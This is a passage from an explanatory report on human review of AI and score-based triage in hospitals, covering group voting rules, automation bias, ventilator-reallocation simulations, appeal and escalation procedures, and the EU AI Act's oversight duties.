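The Dutch study is more informative about how a group reaches its decision. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, Abma, Olthuis and colleagues (2023) gave eight teams from four hospitals the records of 16 fictitious patients. Each team ranked eight of the patients by deciding who would get the only free bed, who would get a second one, and so on. The 30 participants included nine intensivists (doctors who specialize in intensive care).

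The teams worked from the national guideline, which would bind them by law in a real shortage. It first applies medical criteria for admission and then excludes the frailest patients. If too many patients remain, the team compares their chances of survival, but it may prefer one patient on that basis only if the chances differ by more than 20%. The team then compares expected time in intensive care. After that, the guideline favors health workers who caught COVID-19 while protective equipment was short, then younger age groups. The last step is a random draw.

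The rankings were similar overall, with some exceptions. Four teams considered a 22-year-old woman in hospital after her eighth suicide attempt. Two gave her the first bed, one put her sixth, and one refused her because it thought her need for intensive care was not great enough. The guideline did not include that as a ground for refusal, and Abma and colleagues write that it entitled her to the first available bed. The same teams considered an otherwise healthy 40-year-old man with Down syndrome. Two lowered his priority because they expected him to take longer to come off the ventilator, while the other two discussed this but decided not to count it.

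Members did correct one another. In one session, a doctor who was not an intensivist noticed that a man with pneumonia had moved his bed downstairs to avoid the stairs. His file gave no frailty score, so the team worked one out from details like this and concluded that the guideline excluded him. Another team also scored him as too frail, but two others never discussed his frailty and left him on the list. A group has more people who might catch such a detail than a doctor working alone, but one of them still has to notice it and mention it.

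Teams also skipped steps, often without realizing it. Sometimes one member said that patient A had a better prognosis than patient B and the discussion stopped there, without anyone checking whether the difference reached 20%. Some members deliberately got around the threshold. Two intensivists in a focus group described how a team could argue a 10% difference up to 20% to avoid drawing lots. In Washington, one physician would have moved up a pregnant patient on the border between two categories, although the task was to judge survival alone.

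The intensivists' view of the prognosis usually decided the matter. This is sensible, since they know most about it, and most of their colleagues didn't mind. But if everybody else on a team of four follows the intensivist, one person is in effect making the decision. One doctor worried that much of the process rested on a single person's estimate, and wondered what a different intensivist would have thought.

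### How a voting rule changes the errors

When members judge separately, the rule for combining their votes has a large effect. Suppose three reviewers each accept or reject the software's recommendation. Each has a catch rate of 0.7 and a false override rate of 0.3, and their mistakes are independent.

Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each has a 0.7 probability of rejecting a wrong recommendation and a 0.3 probability of rejecting a correct one. Under a majority rule, the group rejects a wrong recommendation if all three reject it (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so its catch rate is 0.784. If any one reviewer can stop the recommendation, the group misses a wrong one only when all three miss it, so the catch rate is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. If all three must reject it, the catch rate is 0.343. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 in these calculations gives the group's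 false override rates.

| Rule for rejecting the recommendation | Catch rate | False override rate | Review lowers total errors if the software is right less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 0.700 | 0.300 | 70% |
| Majority of three | 0.784 | 0.216 | 78% |
| Any one of three | 0.973 | 0.657 | 60% |
| All three together | 0.343 | 0.027 | 93% |

The last column applies the earlier inequality for catch rates. Of the other rules, only majority vote both catches more errors and rejects fewer sound recommendations than a lone reviewer. Letting any one reviewer stop a recommendation catches nearly every error but rejects about two sound recommendations in three. Requiring all reviewers to agree before stopping a recommendation almost never rejects a sound one but lets through about two errors in three.

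If the software is wrong for 200 patients in 1,000, a lone reviewer leaves 300 errors in total, a majority vote leaves 216, letting any one reviewer override the software leaves 531, and requiring unanimity leaves 153. Only unanimity leaves fewer errors than the 200 made without review. If just one false override in ten does any harm, the totals fall to 84 for the lone reviewer, about 60 for the majority, 58 for any one reviewer, and 134 for unanimity, which is then the worst of the four.

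The choice of rule therefore depends on the consequences of a false alarm, in which staff reject sound advice. In an emergency department, this often means that a patient is seen sooner than necessary, which is usually harmless unless the department is full. When two patients need the same ventilator, it means that the ventilator goes to the patient who is less likely to benefit. A hospital could reasonably let any nurse raise a patient's urgency but require several people to agree before overriding a ventilator ranking, provided the hospital has evidence that the ranking is sound.

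### Reviewers who see the same advice

The figures in the table assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Three people looking at the same recommendation do not, for two reasons.

AI advice can sway all the reviewers in the same direction. If automation bias lowers the catch rate of each of three reviewers from 0.7 to 0.4, a majority catches only 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352 of the errors. That is less than each member would catch alone, and about half of what one reviewer would catch if the advice had not swayed them. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is right more often than a single voter when each is right more than half the time, but wrong more often when each is wrong more than half the time.

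Deference also helps in one way, because reviewers who trust the software reject less of its sound advice. If each reviewer's false override rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the majority's would fall to 0.028. A majority of deferential reviewers would then have almost the same two rates as a unanimity rule among independent ones. Rejecting the software's advice would in practice require something close to unanimity, even though the hospital's written policy called for a majority vote.

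The other reason is that some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 40% of the software's errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them. The other 60% are subtle, and each reviewer has an even chance of catching each one. Each reviewer then catches 70% of all errors. A majority of three also has an even chance of catching each subtle error, so it catches 70% too, no more than one reviewer alone.

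Shared information causes the same problem even without software. Every member of a Washington team read the same short form, which a researcher had filled in from the patient's chart. If the researcher had missed a diagnosis, the whole team would have missed it. An AI recommendation based on the same record repeats the omission and adds a numerical score, which can look like confirmation. Discussion may reveal the missing fact, as it did with the bed downstairs, but it can also lead other members to adopt the first speaker's opinion.

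The drop to 0.4 is an assumption. The Washington and Dutch teams judged patients without AI advice, so their results cannot show how far a group would defer to it.

### Germany's two-doctor rule

Section 5c of Germany's Protection Against Infection Act, in force from December 2022, applied when a communicable disease had contributed to a shortage of intensive care. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), two doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree on who would receive treatment. They could consider only the current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty as such.

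Under a draft of the law by the health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium), if the two doctors disagreed, they would call in a third who was equally qualified, and the majority would decide. The Library of Congress gives the minimum experience in intensive care as two years, whereas the bill that the German hospital federation (Deutsche Krankenhausgesellschaft) quoted required several years.

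For a yes-or-no decision, the draft's procedure gives the same result as a majority of three and needs fewer doctors. With the rates used above, the first two doctors both reject a wrong recommendation 49% of the time and split 42% of the time, so the hospital has to find a third doctor in only 42% of cases. The third doctor rejects the recommendation in 70% of the splits, which brings the total to 0.784 again. Separate examinations also make the two doctors more likely to make different mistakes, provided that they form their opinions before looking at the same score or speaking to each other.

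The rule no longer applies. Fourteen doctors and their union, the Marburger Bund, challenged it as a restriction on their freedom to practice and to choose treatment, according to Germany's disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat. The Federal Constitutional Court decided the case on September 23, 2025 and published its order on November 4. It declared section 5c incompatible with occupational freedom under Article 12 of the constitution, and void (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

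The court held that the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which the constitution leaves to the states, so it did not examine the content of the rule, including the requirement that two doctors agree. Two of the eight judges dissented. The decision applies retroactively, as if the section had never been in force, but a 2021 ruling still obliges lawmakers to protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree quickly on uniform rules.

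### Good teams and bad rules

Section 5c also forbade doctors to take a ventilator or bed from one patient for the sake of another. Two doctors who agreed on every case would still have had to follow this ban, whatever its effect on the number of survivors. Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues tried to estimate that effect in *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024). They used records of 1,083 intensive care patients in Augsburg to simulate a full 60-bed unit with a queue, and compared ten policies. These included leaving everybody in place (as the German law required), replacing patients at random, and replacing those with the worst scores for acute illness.

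Mortality in the unit was about 24% when every patient kept their bed. The best policy, which used an intensive care severity score called SAPS II, reduced it to 5.7% in the most crowded scenario. Bartenschlager and colleagues conclude that the German law would have led to more deaths. Their measure may exaggerate the gap because it counts only deaths among patients in the unit. If a policy moves the sickest patients out and healthier ones in, mortality in the unit falls even if the sickest then die outside it. Some of the healthier patients might also have survived without an intensive care bed.

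The New York simulation is the better test because it compares the patients who lose a ventilator with those who gain one. New York State's guideline ranks patients by SOFA score and gives those selected a ventilator for a trial period. Staff recalculate the score after two days, after five days, and every two days after that. A patient who has not improved enough can lose the ventilator to another patient.

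*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023) applied these rules to 674 patients whom one health system had put on ventilators during the crisis period of spring 2020. No patient actually lost a ventilator, so the researchers knew who had survived with one. Across 10,000 runs, the guideline withheld or withdrew ventilators from an average of 164 patients, 44.4% of whom would have survived with one. Among the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator, 34.8% survived. If each of the 164 ventilators went to one new patient, about 73 patients who would have survived with a ventilator went without one, and about 57 patients survived on a reallocated one, a net loss of around 16 lives.

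Nearly all of the rationing (94.8%) took place after a trial period. About 67 of the patients had been on a ventilator for at least a week with a favorable SOFA score that had stopped improving. The guideline counted the lack of improvement against them, yet about 61% of them, or around 41 people, would have survived with continued ventilation. They made up more than half of all the patients who would have survived but lost their ventilators under the guideline. The California working group had warned in June 2020 that COVID-19 patients might need a ventilator for 21 days or longer, so a week without progress was probably a poor predictor of death.

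The computer followed the guideline exactly, without fatigue, favoritism or arithmetic mistakes, so triage teams that did the same would have produced the same result. Better voting could not have helped, because every member could have checked the score, agreed that it had not improved and voted to remove the ventilator. When the researchers revised the priority categories, the share of patients who lost a ventilator but would have survived with one fell from 44.4% to 25.3%.

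### Reviewing a case and approving a rule

Hospitals need people to check individual triage decisions and people to approve the rule behind them. A triage team or review committee checks whether staff applied the rule correctly to a particular patient. An ethics board decides whether the hospital should use a scoring system at all. The board may have to settle whether age can count, what information to withhold from the triage team, and whether the score predicts survival in the patients it will be used on.

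The RUHS policy separates decisions about the rule from decisions about individual patients. RUHS changed its allocation formula in advance to protect the vulnerable groups it serves, and its review committee handles appeals over individual allocations once the formula is in use. Similarly, the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group wrote a common framework for the university's hospitals and barred appeals against the framework itself during a crisis, though a doctor can still object that the team added up a score wrongly.

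Reopening the ethics of triage is barred for a good reason, since allocation would stall if the doctor of every patient who lost a decision could do it. But a review committee with that remit would have confirmed most of New York's harmful removals, because the arithmetic was right. Nor could it have seen the pattern in a single case. Removing a ventilator on day seven from a patient with a steady score looks like a sad but correct application of the guideline until somebody examines the outcomes of 67 such patients.

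AI triage software also makes both isolated and systematic errors. A reviewer may notice that a model has overlooked one patient's beta blocker, but only somebody with results from many patients can find out that it underestimates how urgently everybody who takes one needs care. An ethics board's approval applies to the software and patients that the board considered. If the developer updates the model, or many patients arrive with a new disease, the hospital has to check whether the approval still makes sense.

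The California plan covers part of this work. Its review committee oversees the triage process throughout and also handles individual cases. If triage lasts for a long time, the hospital should track the teams' performance and patients' outcomes, including differences by race, sex and income, probably with a dedicated analyst. After the crisis it should publish a report and revise the framework. That report would come too late for patients in a shortage like the one simulated for New York, where all the rationing happened within about 15 days.

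### What hospitals did during the pandemic

Most of these arrangements were never used. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care Brief* (2022), from the US health department's information service for emergency preparedness, reports that hospitals rarely used triage teams during COVID-19 because they did not face a systematic need to ration ventilators and similar equipment. Clinicians nevertheless reported frequent rationing at the bedside, such as deciding when to stop a resuscitation or who should have dialysis first. They improvised these decisions, and ASPR TRACIE notes that they were not necessarily the best ones available. It describes the evidence about triage teams as anecdotal, so "rarely" is not a precise rate.

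A committee can catch the software's mistakes only in the decisions it reviews. Hospitals tend to convene a triage team for an official, visible shortage of a machine such as a ventilator. Staff, beds, dialysis and attention can run short without a declaration, and a model that ranked patients for them would influence decisions that no team reviews.

For these cases, ASPR TRACIE proposes a smaller arrangement in which the bedside clinician decides jointly with an experienced on-call clinician, usually from critical care. Staff would call this consultant when they had to limit a scarce treatment, the patient could suffer serious harm, and the hospital had no policy for the situation. The two would agree on the fairest possible plan, and the consultant would report the problem to the hospital's command center, which might find more supplies or set a common policy for later patients. This arrangement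 gives up the separation between treating patients and allocating resources, since the patient's own clinician is one of the two people who must agree, but it needs only one extra person, who is often already on duty.

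## Escalation, second opinions and appeals

ASPR TRACIE proposes an on-call consultant, who can help only if they answer the phone. A hospital that relies on escalation therefore needs to specify what triggers it, who receives the case, the time limit, how to care for the patient in the meantime, and the default decision if nobody answers.

The escalation path for Mrs Hale, at the triage desk, could fit on a card. If the nurse and the software choose different levels and the nurse is unsure, the nurse calls the senior emergency doctor, who has five minutes to respond. Mrs Hale waits at level 2, the more urgent of the two levels, and stays there if the doctor never calls back. If the hospital changed only the default, so that the software's recommendation stood after five minutes, Mrs Hale would drop to level 3 on a night when the doctor was too busy to respond, without anyone deciding that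 she should.

### What sends a case up

Disagreement between clinician and software is the easiest trigger to automate, if the nurse enters her own level. But it escalates only those of the software's errors that she has already spotted. The nurses in the first worked example, who catch 60% of the software's errors, would escalate 200 of 1,000 cases, and the software would be wrong in 120 of them. The 80 errors they accepted would never reach the senior doctor.

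A hospital can catch some of those 80 by checking where the software's confidence is low. Many risk models produce a probability for each urgency level, so the hospital can escalate cases in which the two most likely levels have similar probabilities, or withhold the recommendation. This fails when the model gives a high probability to the wrong level, which is a particular danger when the decisive fact, like Mrs Hale's mottled skin, is not among its inputs.

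A clinician who doubts her own judgment can ask for a second opinion on such observations, but this depends on her suspecting that she might be wrong and being willing to wake a colleague. Junior doctors ask more often than senior ones, and a senior doctor who is confident but wrong won't ask for a second look.

If every withdrawal of a ventilator goes to review, confident mistakes are included, because review doesn't depend on anyone having doubts. Fixed reassessment times like New York's also let the hospital plan for the work, since it knows on Monday which patients may need a review on Wednesday. The drawback is that reviewers also spend time on obvious cases.

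Finally, the patient or family may ask. Relatives often know things that nobody has recorded, as Mrs Hale's daughter did, but they can question a decision only if someone tells them about it. At a National Academies workshop on crisis standards of care, recorded in *Ethical and Legal Considerations* (2021), the journalist Sheri Fink described a woman with a chronic illness who needed oxygen after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. The field hospital was short of oxygen and reserved it for surgery. Staff planned to wean the woman off it slowly, but nobody told her or carried out the plan. They moved her elsewhere without oxygen, and she went into respiratory crisis. The next hospital treated her, and she lived for several more months.

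Fink's other example is Bellevue Hospital in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when the intensive care unit expected to have six working power outlets for 50 patients. Staff ranked the patients in a way Fink considered defensible. The head nurse told her the staff had no guidance on how to tell the families of those who would not get an outlet.

### The University of California rules

Under the plan by the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group, the attending physician can appeal a triage decision. Another licensed member of the patient's care team, such as a nurse, respiratory therapist or clinical social worker, can also appeal after consulting the attending. Patients and relatives cannot file an appeal themselves. The hospital should explain the triage and appeals process to them in writing and in plain language, and the attending should consider their concerns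 when deciding whether to appeal.

The only permitted ground for appeal is that the triage team did not follow the policy, which in practice means that it got the score wrong. The appeal goes first to the triage officer or team, and the review committee decides it. The committee checks again for catastrophic conditions and recalculates the score from all the relevant information, so it could discover, for example, that a blood result belonged to someone else. Ideally, it decides within 30 minutes of the request.

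The committee reviews some cases without an appeal. It must review every decision to take a ventilator or other scarce resource from one patient and give it to another before the move happens, and every priority given to a patient who cannot make decisions and has nobody to decide for them. Greater El Monte Community Hospital's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021) copies much of the plan, including the automatic review before a ventilator is moved to another patient.

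This automatic review looks feasible. In the New York simulation, about 155 patients lost their ventilators after a trial period, all within roughly 15 days. If each review took half an hour, a committee would have needed about five hours a day to cover the entire health system.

The committee that gave Mrs Hale her ventilator was more generous than the California rules allow, because her doctor never claimed that anyone had miscalculated her score. Her total of 9 was correct, since SOFA scores the kidneys mainly by the level of creatinine in the blood, whether the damage is new or ten years old. Even a successful appeal might not have changed the outcome. The California plan gives two points for acute illness to any patient with a SOFA score from 6 to 9, so Mrs Hale would have received the same points as the other patient, who scored 8, whether her own score was 9 or 7. Other conditions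 or a tiebreaker would then have decided between them.

Appeals limited to calculation errors would catch even fewer mistakes if the score came from a learned risk model, because software rarely miscalculates. Its errors come from bad data, missing facts, and patterns in past patients that do not fit the current one. For appeals to catch these errors, the hospital would have to let a doctor argue that an input was wrong or that the model left out something important about the patient.

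Under the California plan, staff should stabilize an unstable patient as usual, with a ventilator if necessary, until the triage team can assess them. But the plan's appeals rules don't specify what happens if a review runs past 30 minutes. If the dispute is about taking a ventilator away, the patient presumably keeps it, since the review has to happen before the ventilator is removed. A patient appealing to get a ventilator has no such protection, and the last one may go to somebody else during the review.

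### New York's combination

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015), the advisory body that wrote the state's ventilator guideline, compared appeals made before a decision takes effect with regular review of past decisions, and recommended combining the two. Staff would hear urgent appeals only about procedural or technical faults, for example if a triage team had ordered a ventilator withdrawn without considering all the relevant clinical criteria. Reviewers would also go through all cases periodically to check that staff were following the guideline and to improve later decisions.

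| | University of California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can seek a review | The attending physician or another licensed member of the care team | Physicians, patients and family members |
| Grounds | The team did not follow the policy or got the score wrong | A procedural or technical fault |
| Time limit | Ideally 30 minutes | None in the appeals section |
| Review without a request | Before every reallocation, and for patients with nobody to decide for them | Periodic review of all cases afterwards |

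New York's rules are meant to give families a way to object, but a withdrawal can go ahead without review if nobody does. California's rules don't let families file objections, but they require a review before every withdrawal. A patient who arrives alone would therefore do better under California's rules, though one with a determined relative might do better under New York's.

New York also lets the appeals process vary with conditions in the emergency. If the disease gives patients time before they need a ventilator, hospitals can hear appeals before deciding. If hospitals have no staff to spare for urgent appeals, they may have to rely on periodic review alone. Patients would then lose the chance to appeal in the worst shortages, when triage teams are also most likely to be tired and rushed.

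### The case for and against appeals

The Task Force supports urgent appeals mainly because they can correct a mistake before it kills someone. They can also expose repeated errors or abuse sooner than periodic review would, and they give people a reason to trust the system. Periodic review is easier to schedule but comes too late for a patient who has already lost a ventilator. Even periodic review may be too much to manage in a crisis. According to Indiana's plan, which the Task Force cites, shortages could make careful records impossible, and saving lives takes priority over analyzing decisions afterwards.

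The Task Force warns that urgent appeals take staff and time and cause delay. Triage decisions might go against so many patients that appeals would overwhelm the reviewers. Doctors have a duty to advocate for their own patients and may challenge a withdrawal of treatment even when the patient has little chance of surviving. Members of the public in the Task Force's focus groups concluded that real-time review was not possible in a pandemic.

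The Task Force adds that an appeal is unlikely to change a decision that complied with the guideline, because the criteria are purely clinical. This argument is weaker, because appeals are meant to find decisions that did not comply, and the number of those remains an open question.

An appeal can also be unfair to a patient who is not represented at the hearing. Matthew Wynia of the University of Colorado told the National Academies workshop about the "rule of rescue", the tendency to spend a disproportionate amount on an identified person in danger. A committee hears about the appellant by name, from a doctor who wants to save them. If the appeal succeeds, the appellant gets the ventilator instead of another patient, whose doctor may not know about the hearing. The committee could reduce this bias by reviewing both patients' files with the names removed.

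Patients with persistent doctors or relatives are more likely to get a hearing, whatever the merits of their case. Suppose a triage team wrongly refuses ventilators to ten patients, and only five of them have someone who will object. A committee that hears only appeals can then correct at most five of the ten errors, even if it never makes a mistake itself. California's automatic reviews help patients who have nobody to represent them, but not those whose families are present and too intimidated to ask for a review.

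Planners have also questioned whether it is enough to check that a team applied the score correctly. John Hick, an emergency physician at the University of Minnesota, told the workshop that SOFA was not designed to predict an individual patient's outcome. He argued against using it to compare a patient who has a resource with one who needs it. In his view, a good process for bringing clinical expertise into triage matters more than fixed rules, which have to change with each disease and disaster. His view supports broader grounds for appeal, though he was speaking about triage in general.

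In *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, Han and Koch (2020), who had both worked for the Task Force, pointed out that COVID-19 patients needed a ventilator for a median of 10 to 14 days. They advised against strict use of New York's checks at 48 and 120 hours. A doctor whose patient was about to lose a ventilator on day five could have cited this advice but would still have had no ground for an appeal.

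Racial bias in a score raises the same difficulty. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model hospital policy, cites evidence that existing risk scores overestimate mortality for Black patients compared with white patients. A Black patient whose score was calculated correctly could therefore rank too low and have no grounds for appeal. The policy addresses this by changing the rule. It favors a better calibrated score and adds a correction that can account for poverty in the patient's neighborhood.

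Disability advocates' objections mostly concern the rules as well. They worry, for example, that people who use a ventilator every day could lose it under New York's guideline. The Task Force exempted these patients while they stayed in long-term care but not once they arrived at an acute care hospital, which Han and Koch acknowledge might deter them from going. An appeal over a technical fault would not help such a patient. California avoids part of the problem by ruling out the reallocation of patients' personal home ventilators.

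Advocates took the dispute outside the hospital. Disability Rights New York filed a federal civil rights complaint about the guideline on April 7, 2020, and the New York Civil Liberties Union wrote to the same federal office nine days later (NYCLU, 2020). In January 2022, the National Disability Rights Network was still raising the worry about everyday ventilator users in a brief to a federal appeals court (NDRN, 2022). A complaint can change the rule for later patients, but it takes too long to help someone who needs a ventilator immediately.

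Advocates also worried about having no rules. The Center for HIV Law and Policy's *Essential Elements Of New York Guidelines For Allocation Of Health Care Resources*, a letter to state and city officials, warned that without clear state guidance, hospitals might improvise triage policies that ration critical care away from disabled patients. Without rules, triage decisions are also harder to appeal, because a doctor cannot show that the team broke one.

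### When the queue makes the decision

An escalation path can work well on a quiet day and fail on the day the hospital needs it. Suppose an emergency department receives 24 patients an hour, and one senior doctor reviews the escalated cases, spending 15 minutes on each. If staff escalate 10% of patients, the doctor receives 2.4 cases an hour, or 36 minutes of work. In general, the minutes of review work per hour are

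arrivals per hour × share escalated × minutes per review.

Once the result passes 60, one doctor cannot keep up. In this department that happens when staff escalate more than one patient in six.

Queues form well before that point, because cases do not arrive at even intervals. Write *u* for the share of the hour that the doctor spends on reviews and *m* for the minutes per review. If cases arrive at random and every review takes the same time, the average wait before a review starts is

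*u* × *m* / (2 × (1 − *u*)).

| Share escalated | Cases per hour | Review work per hour | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 2.4 | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 12.5% | 3.0 | 45 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 3.6 | 54 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 | 72 minutes | Keeps growing |

At 10%, the average case takes 26 minutes. That is within a 30-minute limit like California's, counted from the request to the decision, but the department would still miss the limit for a fair number of patients. At 12.5%, the average case takes about 38 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

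If staff escalate 20% of patients, the doctor's backlog grows by 12 minutes of work every hour. If the queue starts empty, the doctor can no longer decide new cases in time after about an hour and a quarter. If late cases get the default decision, the doctor decides at most four of the 4.8 cases that arrive each hour, and at least one in six gets the default. The result is the same if staff escalate 10% of patients but arrivals double to 48 an hour, as they might after a train crash.

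If the default is the software's recommendation, that recommendation settles cases that somebody thought doubtful enough to escalate. The log should mark these cases as undecided, or it will look as if a senior doctor agreed with the software. If the default is the more urgent level, the harm is smaller, because fewer than one extra patient an hour joins the front of the queue.

A second doctor would bring the load at 20% back to 36 minutes each, but that doctor would have to stop treating patients. Ten-minute reviews would cut the total to 48 minutes but might miss more errors. The hospital could also raise the threshold for escalation during a surge. That would shorten the queue, but cases that no longer qualify would get no second opinion and would in effect receive the default decision sooner.

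Suppose ten proposed withdrawals in intensive care all come up at the morning assessment, and the committee takes half an hour to review each one. The tenth patient's review starts four and a half hours after the first, although the committee has enough time in the day for all ten. Spreading the assessments over the day would remove most of the wait without extra staff.

When two patients need the same ventilator, any default puts one of them at a disadvantage. Leaving the ventilator where it is favors whoever got it first. Other defaults give patients the benefit of the doubt. In California, the triage team adds no points for a major long-term illness if nobody with the right expertise is available to assess it. In New York, the team may assume that a patient has none of the conditions that rule out a ventilator if the medical information is not readily available. Both rules protect patients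 from being penalized on a guess, but a patient with ten years of well-kept records can lose the ventilator to one who arrived with none.

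## What the law requires of human review, and who is liable

The appeal rules in California and New York come from hospital plans and state guidelines. Planners can rewrite these before the next epidemic, but hospitals have less choice about legislation. The European Union has made human oversight of AI triage a legal duty, though it does not yet bind hospitals. The United States has no single federal law of this kind, so an American nurse who overrides software depends on device regulation, discrimination law, state nursing law and her employer's promises.

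### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or triages emergency patients. Read literally, though, the clumsy wording covers priority in the "dispatching" of patient triage systems, which makes little sense.

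The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what the point covers. Software that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment, and so is a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis. The point does not cover software that schedules appointments or software that estimates healing times to help a hospital plan its beds.

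Adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a system that flags life-threatening calls in a queue and leaves every decision to the call-taker. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it does not take a system out of that category. The draft exempts a tool that shows an on-site commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, because it presents facts without evaluating them. If the same tool sorted the casualties by urgency, it would presumably lose the exemption.

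The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers its outputs rather than just following rules people wrote. It therefore doesn't cover a SOFA score, and it probably doesn't cover the Dutch telephone questionnaire either. The Act also excludes systems that armed forces or security services use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### What Article 14 requires of the software

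Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, usually the company that develops the software. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
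- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Mrs Hale's nurse must therefore be able to replace level 3 with level 2, and she should know that the software has no information about mottled skin. A rule that let nurses raise urgency but never lower it would fit badly with the article, because a nurse could not override a recommendation that was too urgent. A provider might argue that the restriction is proportionate, since it protects patients from under-triage.

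Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that human reviewers must catch. A provider could supply an override button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and nurses might still accept most of the wrong recommendations. It is debatable whether people could oversee such a system "effectively", and a regulator would need evidence from actual use to decide.

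The article requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The AI Act sets no such requirement for triage, whereas Germany's former two-doctor rule did. A hospital can still choose to require two people to agree.

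### What hospitals must do

A hospital that uses the software is a "deployer", and its main duties are in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if the hospital has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health or safety. Before introducing the system, the hospital must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

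Article 26's requirement for authority and support could be its most useful part for nurses. A department that told nurses they could override the system but disciplined them for slowing the queue would have trouble showing that the nurses had authority. Support could include a senior doctor available by phone. But Article 26 sets no staffing ratio or minimum time per patient, so a hospital and a regulator could disagree about how much support is enough.

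Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. These logs help only if they also include overrides that nurses make aloud, as they did in the Dutch stroke calls.

A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to address their staff's "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty in July 2026. Hospitals must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. For a nurse who oversees a high-risk system, the stricter training requirement in Article 26 will matter more once it applies.

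### When the duties start

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices and similar products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Before the first of these new dates, no hospital in the EU has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26.

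The date for triage software depends on whether it is also a medical device. Software usually counts as one if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as predicting how an individual patient's illness will develop. If an outside body must assess the device before sale, the software is high-risk under Article 6(1), which has the later date. Most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

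| Triage software | Date for the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Not a medical device | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical device that needs no outside assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | August 2, 2028, on the most natural reading of the draft guidelines |
| Already on the market by the relevant date, with no significant design change since | None, unless intended for public authorities, which have until August 2, 2030 |

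The third row is disputed. The European Commission's draft puts triage software under Annex III if Article 6(1) does not apply, which suggests that a system follows only one route. Osborne Clarke read the draft as saying that both routes apply at once. If so, the Annex III duties could apply to a device from December 2027, eight months earlier. Under the European Union's Omnibus, a system can be covered by both device law and Annex III, and the provider must then follow the assessment procedure in device law. The Omnibus does not settle which date applies. The draft's wording favors the later date, but the draft is not binding, so a cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier one.

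The dispute also affects patients' rights. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that harm them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. These duties do not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If a system can be high-risk by only one of the two routes, Mrs Hale would have a right to know about simple queue-ranking software but not, under these provisions, about a more sophisticated device that predicted her risk of sepsis.

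The Omnibus could also narrow the oversight rules for devices. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including the oversight rules in Article 14, can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may not use this power to lower the overall level of protection or to limit the hospital's duties in Article 26.

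The exemption for older software may matter more than any of this. It applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a company sells the first copy of a triage product in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private hospital could buy another copy in 2030 without triggering the high-risk rules. This would give developers a reason to leave an old model unchanged even when it needs correcting.

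Public authorities do not get this permanent exemption, but not every hospital with public patients is a public authority. For a neighboring part of Annex III, the Commission's draft relies on court rulings that treat bodies within the state administration, and some others with special legal powers, as public authorities. A state-run hospital would probably count as one, and an ordinary private hospital probably would not.

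### American rules on software and hospitals

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical software, not the nurses who use it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation.

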